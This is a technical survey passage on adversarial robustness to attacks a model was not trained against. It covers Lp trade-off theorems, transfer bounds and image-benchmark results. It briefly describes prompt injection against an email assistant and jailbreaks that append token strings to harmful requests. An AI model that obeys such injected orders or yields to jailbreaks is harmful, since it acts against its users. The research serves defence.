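Suppose a classifier must separate two classes, +1 and −1, using 101 numerical features. For a typical member of class +1, the first feature equals 1 and the other hundred each equal 0.2. For class −1, the signs are reversed. The classifier gives the first, strong feature a weight of 1 and each weak feature the same weight $b$, then predicts the class from the sign of the weighted sum. For a typical member of class +1, this sum is $1 + 20b$.

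One attacker may change every feature by up to 0.3. This is an $L_\infty$ attack, whose size is the largest change to any single feature. Another attacker has a budget of 1.5 for the length of the whole change, meaning the square root of the sum of the squared changes. This is an $L_2$ attack. Both want to lower the score as far as possible, and the margin is whatever score remains afterwards:

$$m_\infty(b) = 1+20b-0.3\,(1+100b), \qquad m_2(b) = 1+20b-1.5\sqrt{1+100b^2}.$$

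The classifier is still right if the margin is positive. Both formulas follow from a general rule in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning. An attack of a given size lowers a linear score by that size times the length of the weights, measured in the dual norm. For an $L_\infty$ attack, that length is the sum of the weights' absolute values.

The $L_\infty$ margin simplifies to $0.7 - 10b$, so any weight on the weak features reduces it, and $L_\infty$ training sets $b = 0$. The attack lowers the strong feature from 1 to 0.7, but it lowers each weak feature from 0.2 to −0.1, a value typical of the wrong class. An $L_2$ attacker can use the whole budget to lower the strong feature from 1 to −0.5. If the attacker spreads the same budget over the weak features, each falls by only 0.15 and stays positive. $L_2$ training therefore puts much more weight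 on the weak features, with $b = 0.2$.

| Weight $b$ on each weak feature | Margin under the $L_\infty$ attack | Margin under the $L_2$ attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (trained on $L_\infty$) | 0.7 | −0.5 |
| 0.06 | 0.1 | about 0.45 |
| 0.2 (trained on $L_2$) | −1.3 | about 1.65 |

The raw $L_2$ margin keeps growing as $b$ rises past 0.2, but only because larger weights inflate every score. Dividing the margin by the length of the weight vector corrects for this, and the normalized margin peaks at $b = 0.2$. Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020) proved in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* that the same choices are best when the features also carry random Gaussian noise. Against $L_2$ attacks, the best weights are proportional to the average feature values. Against $L_\infty$ attacks, the best linear classifier shrinks each average by the attack size and drops any feature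 whose average is smaller than that, so it drops the feature with average 0.2 when the attack size is 0.3.

Any classifier with $b$ between about 0.028 and 0.07, such as $b = 0.06$, withstands both attacks. But training on only one of the attacks doesn't produce one. $L_\infty$ training reduces $b$ to 0, and $L_2$ training leaves it well above 0.07.

A developer who identifies both attacks in advance can train a compromise classifier, but it will be less robust to each attack than a classifier specialised for that attack. At the best value, about $b = 0.045$, each margin divided by the length of the weights is about 0.23, while the two specialised classifiers reach 0.70 and 0.74 against their own attacks. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, trained neural networks against several known attacks. At each step of the search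 for a perturbation, they tried an $L_\infty$, an $L_2$ and an $L_1$ step (the size of an $L_1$ attack is the sum of the absolute changes) and kept whichever raised the loss most.

A more flexible classifier wouldn't remove the problem. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (2019) proves that linear classifiers are optimal under attack when two equally common Gaussian classes have opposite means and the same spread. If the example included such Gaussian noise, a neural network trained on the $L_\infty$ attack could at best match the linear classifier with $b = 0$, which fails against the $L_2$ attack.

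### Pairs of attacks that no classifier can withstand

The compromise is possible only because the two attacks are fairly weak. Suppose the $L_\infty$ attack grows from 0.3 to 0.4 and the $L_2$ attack from 1.5 to 2. A classifier can still withstand either one alone, since $b = 0$ leaves a margin of 0.6 under the first and $b = 0.2$ leaves about 0.53 under the second. But the $L_\infty$ attacker can now lower each weak feature of a typical member of class +1 from 0.2 to −0.2, leaving the strong feature at 1. The $L_2$ attacker can raise the strong feature of a typical member of class −1 from −1 to 1. The two altered inputs are identical, so one of the attacks succeeds whichever label the classifier gives, however much data or computing power is available.

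*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) proves that robustness to one type of perturbation can rule out robustness to another, and calls such pairs mutually exclusive perturbations. In its model, a strong feature matches the label with some fixed probability and otherwise has the opposite sign. There are also $d$ weak features, each with Gaussian noise around an average of $\eta$ or $-\eta$, depending on the class. $\eta$ shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{d}$, so each weak feature carries almost no information about the label on its own, but together they remain informative. One attacker makes $L_\infty$ changes of size $2\eta$ and the other makes $L_1$ changes of size 2. Every classifier has an error rate of at least 1/2 when averaged over the two attacks, so none does better than always answering +1.

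The collision in the constructed example explains this result too. The $L_\infty$ attacker can reverse the averages of all the weak features, and the $L_1$ attacker can reverse the strong feature. If the $L_\infty$ attacker perturbs class +1 and the $L_1$ attacker perturbs class −1, the inputs from both classes follow the same distribution, so no classifier can tell the two classes apart.

They proved a similar conflict between $L_\infty$ changes and small rotations or shifts of an image. Here the features form a grid, and the attacker can move the strong feature to any of $N$ positions. Shifts of up to three pixels in each direction give 49 positions. A classifier can ignore those positions and use the remaining weak features, but then the $L_\infty$ attack defeats it. If it uses the strong feature, the attacker can hide that feature among the weak ones. The average error is at least 1/2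 minus a term that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$.

An attacker can also combine two kinds of change, dividing the total allowed change between them. Tramèr and Boneh showed that, against a linear classifier, the combination is no stronger than the better of the two attacks alone if both are limited by an $L_p$ norm, the family that includes $L_1$, $L_2$ and $L_\infty$. But combining $L_\infty$ changes with rotations produces a stronger attack than either alone, even against a linear classifier. A developer could therefore list both kinds of attack, train the model until it resists each, and still leave it vulnerable to the combination.

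These theorems concern artificial data, which Tramèr and Boneh describe as much simpler than real data. They say the theorems don't prove that adversarial examples are inevitable in practice. They suspect that real networks learn superficial patterns with some of the same properties, and their experiments on images showed a trade-off, though a much milder one. The conflict also depends on the sizes of the attacks, as the constructed example shows, so proving it for one pair of sizes doesn't prove it for smaller ones.

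Later work has used the term more loosely. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) applies it to 21 attacks and counts a pair as exclusive when improving robustness to one reduces robustness to the other. Training on $L_p$ attacks helped against most "semantic" attacks, such as natural-looking corruptions of an image, but training on most semantic attacks tended to reduce $L_p$ robustness.

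### What theory can promise about an unknown attack

Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, tried to bound how much worse a model does when the attacker isn't the one it was trained for. They call the threat model used in training the source, $S$, and the one the attacker follows the target, $T$. The perturbation sets for an input $x$ are $S(x)$ and $T(x)$, and both include $x$.

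An attacker is foreseen if the target $T$ lies inside the source $S$, in which case robustness carries over automatically, and unforeseen if $T$ strictly contains $S$. These definitions leave out targets that only partly overlap with the source, but the developer can handle those by letting $T$ be the union of the old attacks and the new ones. For the email assistant, $S$ could cover orders in emails, and $T$ orders in emails or calendar invitations.

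Let $L_S(f)$ and $L_T(f)$ be the average worst-case losses of a model $f$ under the two threat models, and $\hat L_S(f)$ the source loss measured on the training examples. Then

$$L_T(f)-\hat L_S(f) = \big[L_T(f)-L_S(f)\big] + \big[L_S(f)-\hat L_S(f)\big].$$

The second bracket is the usual difference between training examples and new ones, which more training examples generally reduce. The first bracket comes from the change of attack, and collecting more photographs or emails doesn't by itself reduce it.

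To bound the first bracket, Dai and colleagues split the model into a feature extractor $h$, which turns an input into a list of numbers, and a classifier $g$ that makes the decision from them. They define the variation of $h$ over a threat model $N$ as

$$V(h,N)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal D}\max_{x_1,x_2\in N(x)}\lVert h(x_1)-h(x_2)\rVert_2 .$$

This is the greatest distance between the features of two allowed versions of the same input, averaged over inputs. The bound is

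$$L_T(f)-L_S(f)\le \rho\,\sigma\,V(h,T).$$

The bound assumes that $T$ contains $S$ and that the loss and the classifier satisfy Lipschitz conditions. The loss may change by at most $\rho$ times the change in the output of $g$, and that output may change by at most $\sigma$ times the change in the features. The worst alteration in $S(x)$ and the worst in $T(x)$ both belong to $T(x)$, so the distance between their features can't exceed the maximum in the definition. Their losses therefore differ by at most $\rho\sigma$ times that maximum. The error rate doesn't satisfy the condition on the loss, because it jumps from 0 to 1 at the decision boundary, so the bound applies directly to smoother measures, such as the logarithmic loss used in training.

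The right-hand side depends on $T$, so a developer who doesn't know the target can't measure $V(h,T)$ or train the model to reduce it. Dai and colleagues address this with an expansion function $s$, which is increasing and continuous at 0, with $s(0)=0$, and satisfies $V(h,T) \le s(V(h,S))$ for every $h$ the model might learn. If such a function exists, reducing the variation over the source also lowers the bound for the target, even if the developer doesn't know what $s$ is. Variation regularisation therefore adds a penalty on source variation to adversarial training.

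Whether $s$ exists depends on the unknown target. Dai and colleagues proved that $s$ exists when the source and target are both $L_p$ attacks and $h$ is linear, with a limit on how unevenly it stretches different directions. They also gave a case where $s$ doesn't exist. If the source contains only the unaltered input, every $h$ has zero variation over the source but can still vary a lot over the target.

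The same reasoning applies well beyond that extreme case. Suppose the email assistant could learn features that stay constant when an attacker edits an email but change a lot when an attacker edits an invitation. The features then vary over the target (invitation edits) but not over the source (email edits), so no expansion function exists. A linear extractor can't behave this way over $L_\infty$ changes, because one that is constant over even a small range in every direction is constant everywhere. Neural networks generally don't have this restriction.

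Even a valid expansion function may not help much. In the constructed example, suppose the score is the only feature, the $L_\infty$ attack is the source, and the union of both original attacks is the target. The target variation is never more than five times the source variation, so $s(v)=5v$ is a valid expansion function. For the $L_\infty$-trained classifier, the source variation is 0.6 and the target variation is 3.0. The theorem holds, but a variation of 3.0 lets an attacker lower the score by 1.5, which is more than a typical input's score of 1. The theorem also limits only the gap between two losses, and a useless model whose extractor gives every input the same features has no gap.

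Dai and colleagues acknowledge that their bound can be loose and that they don't know whether expansion functions between $L_p$ attacks exist for neural networks. They measured 315 saved versions of an image classifier for each of two sources. In all four source-target pairs they tried, a straight line with a fairly small slope lay above every point. This result is encouraging for those pairs, but the researchers had to know the target to measure it.

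A newer theorem removes the condition that the target contain the source. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, compare any two attacks, 1 and 2. Let $r_j(x)$ be the furthest that attack $j$ can move the model's outputs from their values on the unaltered input $x$. For $n$ independently drawn inputs, with high probability,

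$$L_1-L_2\le M\,\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(r_1(x_i)+r_2(x_i)\big)+D,$$

where $M$ limits how sharply the loss reacts to the outputs, and $D$ allows for sampling error. The theorem also requires the loss to have a maximum. If that maximum is 1, then $D$ is only about 0.014 for 10,000 inputs at 95% confidence, so nearly all of the bound comes from the two distances. Training can reduce the distance for the known attack. The distance for the unknown attack stays in the formula, and nothing in the theorem forces it to fall too.

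Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets*, asked whether a learning algorithm needs to know the perturbation set. They gave the algorithm an "attack oracle", which takes a model and an example and either returns a successful attack or certifies that none exists. They proved that, with this oracle, the algorithm can learn without an explicit description of the set, for any family of models that can be learned from a stream of examples with a limited number of mistakes. But as they point out, whoever builds the oracle must specify the set inside it.

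When an imperfect attacker replaces the oracle, their guarantee covers future attacks only if the attacker doesn't adapt. They also studied a learner that watches a real attacker and updates after every successful attack, and they could limit how many attacks succeed in total. For the email assistant, this would mean losing some invoices first, noticing each loss, and working out what the assistant should have done.

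### When robustness does carry over

Robustness transfers most safely when the attacks used in training include the new ones, and a developer can sometimes arrange this by training against a larger set of attacks. Any $L_\infty$ change of size $\varepsilon$ to $d$ features has an $L_2$ length of at most $\varepsilon\sqrt d$, so a model that is robust to all $L_2$ changes up to that length is also robust to the $L_\infty$ change. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) uses this conversion to extend guarantees for $L_2$ attacks to $L_\infty$ and $L_1$ attacks.

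When inputs have many features, an $L_2$ budget large enough to cover an $L_\infty$ attack can easily be too large. In the constructed example, that budget would be about 3.0. Typical members of the two classes are each about 2.24 from the point halfway between them, so an attacker with that budget could move both to the same point. For CIFAR-10 photographs, which have 3,072 pixel values, the standard $L_\infty$ limit of 8/255 allows changes with an $L_2$ length of up to about 1.74, more than three times the usual $L_2$ limit of 0.5.

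Robustness to two very different attacks can also protect against attacks in between. *Provable robustness against all adversarial $l_p$-perturbations for $p\geq 1$* (2019) explains why for linear classifiers, which divide the space of inputs with a flat boundary. If two altered inputs lie on the correct side, so does every point on the line between them. A linear classifier that withstands all $L_1$ and $L_\infty$ changes of given sizes must therefore withstand every weighted average of them.

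Croce and Hein (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single $l_p$-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, applied this to CIFAR-10. At their usual limits, the $L_1$ and $L_\infty$ attacks together cover every $L_2$ change only up to a length of about 0.22. With blends of the two included, the formula gives about 0.61, enough to cover the usual $L_2$ attack without training on it. They conjecture that this holds approximately for neural networks, many of which are piecewise linear. But it requires training on both $L_1$ and $L_\infty$ attacks, and they found that training on only one gave little protection against the other.

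Robustness can also transfer when the new attack lies well outside the trained set but works through the same features. The $L_\infty$-trained classifier in the constructed example puts no weight on the hundred weak features, so an attacker could change each of them by 5, far beyond the 0.3 used in training, without changing the score. That classifier also withstands any $L_2$ attack smaller than 1, even one that changes the strong feature by 0.8. The $L_2$-trained classifier withstands $L_\infty$ attacks up to about 0.238, although the trained set doesn't contain all of them. Similarly, an email assistant that had learned to take orders only from its user would ignore the order in the calendar invitation.

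*Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (2025) gives a theoretical result about attacks on language models that are of the same kind as those in training but longer. It considers jailbreaks that append a string of tokens to a harmful request, and represents them as altered examples in the prompt of a much simplified model. If training alters $M_{\text{train}}$ examples and the attacker alters $M_{\text{test}}$, the bound on the model's error depends on $\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}/M_{\text{train}}$. So if the attacker makes the string four times as long, training on strings twice as long keeps this ratio the same. The result does not cover jailbreaks that use a persuasive story instead of an appended string.

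*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) derives an upper limit on a model's vulnerability from its measured robustness, but the limit holds only if every attack stays within a fixed neighbourhood of the original input. Jailbreaks and prompt injections fall outside that neighbourhood, so the limit doesn't apply to them. The paper also reports that less robust models are often more vulnerable to those attacks. Developers therefore have a reason to measure robustness to small changes, but they can't use the result to calculate how often a prompt injection will succeed.

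## Image classifiers tested on attacks they were not trained on

In theory, training a network on one attack can raise, lower or have no effect on its accuracy against another, so researchers have had to measure the effect on real networks. In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) trained several copies of a network, each on a different attack, and tested every copy on all of them. They used the CIFAR-10 photographs and a ResNet-50, a standard image network with 50 layers. The four attacks were $L_\infty$, $L_2$, spatial warping, which slightly bends the picture, and recolouring, which shifts its colours. The table gives the percentage of photographs each network classified correctly. The last column counts only the photographs it got right under all four attacks.

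| Trained on | No attack | $L_\infty$ | $L_2$ | Warping | Recolouring | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 94.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| $L_\infty$ | 86.8 | 49.0 | 19.2 | 4.8 | 54.5 | 1.0 |
| $L_2$ | 85.0 | 39.5 | 47.8 | 7.8 | 53.5 | 4.0 |
| Warping | 86.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 53.9 | 5.1 | 0.0 |
| Recolouring | 93.4 | 8.5 | 3.9 | 0.0 | 65.0 | 0.0 |

Training against one attack can give some robustness to others, but the amount is uneven and often tiny. Training on $L_\infty$ attacks raised accuracy under $L_2$ attacks from zero to 19.2%, and the network did even better against recolouring than against the attack it had trained on. The same network classified only 4.8% of warped photographs correctly, and training on warping gave almost no protection against anything else. Protection can also transfer mostly in one direction, since the network trained on recolouring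 reached only 8.5% accuracy under $L_\infty$ attacks. The 2025 paper on bandit optimisation found a similar asymmetry between $L_p$ attacks and semantic ones.

The last column matters most to a developer whose attackers can choose their method. Different photographs are vulnerable to different attacks, so an attacker who can try all four does better than one limited to any one of them. The $L_\infty$-trained network's accuracy falls from 49.0% under the expected attack to 1.0% when the attacker can try all four.

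### Two versions of ImageNet-UA

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) built a larger test, ImageNet-UA, in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*. They trained 48 networks against eight attacks at various strengths, using 100 of the classes in ImageNet. Four of the attacks were new. Fog and Snow draw weather over the picture, Gabor covers it with patterned noise, and JPEG alters the compressed form of the image instead of its pixels. The attacker follows the gradient to tune each attack's settings, such as the intensity and direction of the snowflakes. Light snow tuned this way caused more errors than heavy random snow.

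The unforeseen attacks in the test are these four, a warping attack called Elastic, and $L_1$ changes. Kang and colleagues ask developers not to train on any of the six. Because some attacks are harder to resist than others, they score a network relative to what specialised training can achieve. For an attack $A$ at six strengths $\varepsilon_1,\dots,\varepsilon_6$, the score is

$$\mathrm{UAR}(A)=100\times\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{ATA}(A,\varepsilon_k)},$$

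where $\mathrm{Acc}$ is the network's accuracy and $\mathrm{ATA}$ is the best accuracy they reached at that strength by training on $A$ itself. For $L_\infty$ attacks, those best accuracies average 60.5%, so a score of 72.1 corresponds to an average accuracy of about 44%. The table compares five of their networks, with attack sizes on the scale where pixel values run from 0 to 255.

| Training | Accuracy without attack (%) | $L_\infty$ score | Mean score on the six unforeseen attacks |
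|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7 | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| $L_\infty$, size 4 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| $L_\infty$, size 32 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| $L_2$, size 2,400 | 76.8 | 79.6 | 50.7 |
| $L_2$, size 4,800 | 68.3 | 80.4 | 50.5 |

Stronger $L_\infty$ training improved resistance to $L_\infty$ attacks but reduced resistance to the unforeseen ones. A developer who tested only on $L_\infty$ attacks would have chosen the network trained at size 32, which was the worse of the two $L_\infty$-trained networks against the unforeseen attacks. Its mean score was still more than twice the ordinary network's.

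The network trained at size 32 was also less accurate on unaltered images, which could have lowered all its scores. But the $L_2$ network trained at size 4,800 was even less accurate on them and still had a mean score of 50.5. Kang and colleagues conclude that $L_\infty$ training at large sizes fits the network to $L_\infty$ changes and that this reduces generalisation. Their conclusion agrees with the linear theory, in which a larger $L_\infty$ attack makes the best classifier drop more features.

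In a later revision of *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019), Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues changed both the attacks and the score, so the numbers in the two versions aren't comparable. The new score is the average accuracy over eight attacks at one medium strength, on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The revision keeps JPEG, Elastic, Snow and Gabor and adds other attacks, including Wood, which lays concentric rings over the image, and Kaleidoscope, which scatters coloured polygons across it. Human raters chose the right label for 91.2% of the attacked images and 95.4% of the originals, so the attacks mostly left the content recognisable.

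An ordinary ResNet-50 averaged 1.6% accuracy on the eight attacks. After $L_\infty$ training with a limit of 8/255, it averaged 10.0%. The trained network's accuracy under $L_\infty$ attacks was 38.9% at a limit of 4/255 and 23.9% at 8/255, the limit used in training. The unforeseen attacks were far more damaging than even the stronger $L_\infty$ attack.

Accuracy also varied widely around the 10.0% average, from 23.9% under Wood to 0.7% under Kaleidoscope. $L_2$ training raised the average to 13.9%, mostly because of one attack, JPEG, under which accuracy was 39.7%, compared with 6.9% for $L_\infty$ training. Both kinds of training lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 76.1% to about 55%.

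Kaufmann and colleagues also ran their attacks with random settings instead of optimised ones. The ordinary ResNet-50 then averaged 55.2% accuracy and the $L_\infty$-trained one 40.6%. Adversarial training therefore made the network worse at classifying randomly distorted images, although it helped when an attacker optimised the same kinds of distortion. Testing a defence with random fog or snow could easily mislead a developer about how well it resists an attacker.

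Some large modern networks did better on the unforeseen attacks without any adversarial training. The best was DINOv2, which was pretrained on a very large scale without labels. It averaged 27.7% on these attacks and 86.1% on unaltered images. Robustness without adversarial training would help developers who can't list the attacks in advance, but DINOv2's 27.7% may be too high. Its accuracy was 15.3% under a standard PGD attack with an $L_\infty$ limit of 4/255, but a stronger combination of attacks at the same limit reduced that to 0.0%. The $L_\infty$-trained ResNet-50 lost only about five points under the stronger attacks. The eight unforeseen attacks all use PGD, so better optimisation might lower DINOv2's score on them too.

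### Training on several attacks

A developer who knows several attacks can include all of them in training. With $k$ attacks and perturbation sets $S_1,\dots,S_k$, the loss for one photograph can be either the average or the worst over the attacks:

$$\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\max_{x'\in S_i(x)}L\big(f_\theta(x'),y\big)\qquad\text{or}\qquad\max_{i}\,\max_{x'\in S_i(x)}L\big(f_\theta(x'),y\big).$$

When training averages the loss over all the attacks, good results against some can offset a failure against another. The worst-case version counts only the most damaging attack on each photograph, which is the same as ordinary adversarial training on the union of the perturbation sets. Both versions need a separate search for every attack at every training step, and Laidlaw and colleagues found that training time therefore grew in proportion to the number of attacks. Picking one attack at random for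 each step takes less computation.

They tested all three on CIFAR-10 with the four attacks from their cross-attack comparison. The following table also includes perceptual adversarial training (their own method) and a perceptual attack that none of the multi-attack networks was trained on.

| Training | No attack | $L_\infty$ | $L_2$ | Warping | Recolouring | All four | Perceptual attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
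| Random attack each step | 85.2 | 22.0 | 23.4 | 1.2 | 46.9 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Average of the four | 86.8 | 39.9 | 39.6 | 20.3 | 64.8 | 14.7 | 1.1 |
| Worst of the four | 84.0 | 25.7 | 30.5 | 40.0 | 63.8 | 21.4 | 1.1 |
| Perceptual, own network | 82.4 | 30.2 | 34.9 | 46.4 | 71.0 | 21.9 | 2.1 |
| Perceptual, separate network | 71.6 | 28.7 | 33.3 | 64.5 | 67.5 | 27.8 | 9.8 |

Training on the worst attack raised accuracy against all four attacks combined to 21.4%, from 4.0% with $L_2$ training, mainly by improving resistance to warping. However, $L_\infty$ robustness was considerably lower, at 25.7% compared with 49.0% for the network trained specifically on that attack. Accuracy on unaltered photographs was hardly lower than with training on one attack. The random method required a manageable amount of computation, but it was no better against the combination than training on $L_\infty$ alone.

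These gains are mostly against attacks the developer listed in advance. All three networks had almost no defence against the perceptual attack. They were not trained on it, just as a network trained only on $L_\infty$ changes is not trained on warping.

Kang and colleagues likewise gained little from adding a second attack. Training on $L_\infty$ and $L_2$ together took twice the computation and gave a best mean score of 50.9 on their six unforeseen attacks, compared with 50.7 for $L_2$ alone. Adding $L_\infty$ attacks to $L_1$ training lowered the score against $L_1$ attacks from 87 to 62 at the largest $L_1$ size they tried.

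Meta Noise Generation, a more elaborate method, did better. It trains a second system to produce the perturbations used to train a network to resist several $L_p$ attacks. When Kaufmann and colleagues tested it on a CIFAR-10 version of their benchmark, the network averaged 51.1% on the unforeseen attacks. They describe this as an increase from 21.4%, the score of a network trained on $L_2$ attacks. Their $L_\infty$-trained network scored 39.8%, so the gain over the better baseline was about 11 points. Training on a few attacks can therefore help against others, though how the developer combines them seems to matter a lot.

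### Using human perception to define the attack space

Instead of adding attacks one by one, Laidlaw and colleagues tried to include every change that a person wouldn't notice. No formula gives the exact boundary of that set, so they approximated it with LPIPS, an existing measure of how different two images look. The measure passes both images through a neural network and compares the activity inside it. If $\phi(x)$ is the list of suitably scaled internal activations for image $x$, the perturbation set is

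$$S(x)=\{x' : \lVert\phi(x')-\phi(x)\rVert_2\le\varepsilon\}.$$

They tested this measure by showing people pairs of original and attacked images for one second each and asking whether the two were the same. Across seven kinds of attack, the share of people who noticed a difference had a correlation of 0.94 with the LPIPS distance computed from the activations of a network called AlexNet. $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ distances, however, varied widely between attacks that people found about equally noticeable. An $L_2$ set large enough to cover all these attacks would include many changes too big for useful training.

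Searching the perceptual set is harder than searching an $L_\infty$ set, because nobody can simply clip each pixel back into range. Their strongest attack, the Lagrangian perceptual attack, instead looks for the image that maximises

$$\mathcal L\big(f(x'),y\big)-\lambda\max\big(0,\lVert\phi(x')-\phi(x)\rVert_2-\varepsilon\big).$$

The term $\mathcal L$ rewards a wrong answer, and the second term penalises only the part of the distance that exceeds the limit. The weight $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty, and the full attack adjusts it until the image stays within the limit. Perceptual training uses a faster version that skips this adjustment, so some of its training images may slightly exceed the limit. The activations can come from the network being trained or from a separate one. On CIFAR-10, perceptual training took about a quarter as long as training on all four listed attacks.

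Perceptual training with a separate network gave 27.8% accuracy under the four attacks combined, higher than the multi-attack methods, even though it was not trained on any of the four. On 100 classes of ImageNet, with JPEG added as a fifth attack, the best perceptually trained network reached 32.5%, compared with 12.3% for $L_2$ training and 0.5% for $L_\infty$ training. Its accuracy on unaltered images was 72.6%, nearly three points lower than the $L_2$-trained network's, compared with 89.1% for ordinary training.

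The four attacks may not have been truly unforeseen. Dai and colleagues object that the perceptual attack is stronger than all of them and that its perturbation set contains a large part of theirs. Results from Laidlaw and colleagues support this, since nearly every image vulnerable to an $L_2$ or warping attack was also vulnerable to the perceptual one. The developer had already included most warped images, without naming warping, by allowing any change that looks small.

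This is still an advantage, because one description can replace a long list of attacks, but the attack space still has to be described. A sticker placed on an object can be visible without changing what the object is, and Laidlaw and colleagues place such attacks outside their set. Perceptual training was also far from securing the set it did describe. The full perceptual attack reduced its accuracy to 9.8% on CIFAR-10 and 2.4% on the 100 ImageNet classes. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest extending the method to text, but an attack on text, as with the email assistant, needn't be a small change.

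The advantage was also smaller on a different collection of attacks. In the later ImageNet-UA tests, Kaufmann and colleagues found that a perceptually trained ResNet-50 averaged 26.2% accuracy on a 100-class subset, compared with 25.0% for $L_2$ training and 17.5% for $L_\infty$ training. Part of the difference comes from the measure, because one serious weakness affects an average less than a score that requires surviving every attack. The attacks are also more varied, and some, such as coloured polygons placed over the image, are easy to see.

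### Making the network's features more stable

Variation regularisation, the penalty that Dai and colleagues derived from their bound, leaves the perturbation set unchanged. For each photograph, they minimise

$$\max_{x'\in S(x)}L\big(f(x'),y\big)+\lambda\max_{x',x''\in S(x)}\lVert h(x')-h(x'')\rVert_2,$$

where $h$ is the feature extractor and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. To compute the penalty, a PGD search moves two altered copies of the photograph at once, looking for the pair whose features are furthest apart. This adds to the cost of training, since the developer now runs two searches.

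On a smaller network, ResNet-18, with $L_\infty$ training on CIFAR-10, the method raised accuracy under a combination of stronger $L_\infty$ changes, $L_2$ changes, warping and recolouring from 2.5% to 12.6%. Nearly all of the gain against individual attacks came from warping and the stronger $L_\infty$ changes, while accuracy under $L_2$ attacks stayed at about 24%. Accuracy on unaltered photographs fell from 82.8% to 72.9%, about as much as combined accuracy rose. With $L_2$ training, combined accuracy rose from 0.3% to 11.8%, while accuracy on unaltered photographs fell by only about three points. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the method with $L_\infty$ training raised combined accuracy by only about one point and lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs by six.

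The penalty works better when combined with perceptual training. At half the perceptual limit that Laidlaw and colleagues used for their best CIFAR-10 result, adding the penalty raised combined accuracy from 2.1% to 24.9%, with 85.1% accuracy on unaltered photographs. Doubling the limit without the penalty gave slightly higher combined accuracy, 27.8%, but only 71.6% accuracy on unaltered photographs. Kaufmann and colleagues found a smaller benefit on their 100-class test, where adding the penalty to perceptual training raised the average from 26.2% to 29.5% but lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs from 75.0% to 69.4%.

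Accuracy under unforeseen attacks can improve without a loss of ordinary accuracy. Kaufmann and colleagues combined $L_\infty$ training at 4/255 with PixMix, a method that varies the training images without attacking the network. On CIFAR-10, this raised average accuracy under the unforeseen attacks from 37.3% to 45.1% and accuracy on unaltered images from 89.3% to 91.4%. PixMix alone reached only 15.0% against the unforeseen attacks, so most of the protection seems to have come from the adversarial training, although the network trained with PixMix alone had a different design.

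*MultiRobustBench* (2023) compared 16 defended networks on nine types of attack, each at 20 strengths. Average robustness over the 180 attacks had improved, but every network did worse than random guessing under the worst attack. This is partly because the worst-case score includes the strongest version of every attack, so a network that does badly against one attack gets a low score however well it does against the other 179.

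### Adding attacks as they appear

A developer who can't foresee an attack can still train on it once somebody has used it. Kang and colleagues describe a similar case in online advertising, where advertisers alter the pixels of their ads to get past ad blockers trained on the previous generation of ads. The blocker's developers can collect the new ads and retrain, but the ads get through in the meantime.

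Retraining from scratch for every new attack takes a lot of computation, so Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues proposed continual robust training in their 2025 paper on evolving adversaries. They start with a network that resists the known attacks and fine-tune it when a new one appears. Fine-tuning on the new attack alone tends to weaken the protection against earlier ones. Their theorem suggests that, once the developer knows both the old and new attacks, training can counter this by penalising how far each one moves the network's outputs.

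If developers add an attack to training after it first succeeds, they don't have to identify it before deployment, but someone still has to notice the attack and reproduce it. Training on an attack also makes it less useful as a test. After a developer trains a network on the Snow attack, for example, accuracy under Snow no longer shows how the network handles something new. Kaufmann and colleagues therefore kept eight core attacks for the final test and offered another eleven to developers for tuning their defences.

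### Removing the perturbation before classification

Unlike adversarial training, purification cleans the image and leaves the classifier unchanged. In *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) used a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to turn noise into realistic pictures by removing the noise in small steps. The model is trained on ordinary images, without any attacks.

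Their method, DiffPure, first adds random noise to the incoming image $x_a$:

$$x(t^*)=\sqrt{\alpha(t^*)}\,x_a+\sqrt{1-\alpha(t^*)}\,\epsilon .$$

Here $\epsilon$ is Gaussian noise, and $\alpha$ falls from 1 towards 0 as the chosen time $t^*$ increases, so a later time adds more noise and keeps less of the original image. The diffusion model then removes the noise, and an ordinary classifier labels the result. Nie and colleagues proved that adding noise brings the distributions of clean and attacked images steadily closer together. But too much noise removes the object in the picture as well as the attack, so the method depends on attacks being small enough to disappear before the object does.

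Nie and colleagues tested DiffPure under the same CIFAR-10 attack limits as Laidlaw and colleagues. They reported accuracies of 70.0% under $L_\infty$ attacks, 70.9% under $L_2$ attacks and 55.0% under warping, with 88.2% on unaltered photographs. DiffPure beat even the networks trained specifically on each attack. However, they measured robust accuracy on only 512 photographs because the attacks take so much computation, so the results have a sampling error of a few points. That could easily account for the one-point lead under warping, but not for the leads of 20 points or more under $L_\infty$ and $L_2$ attacks.

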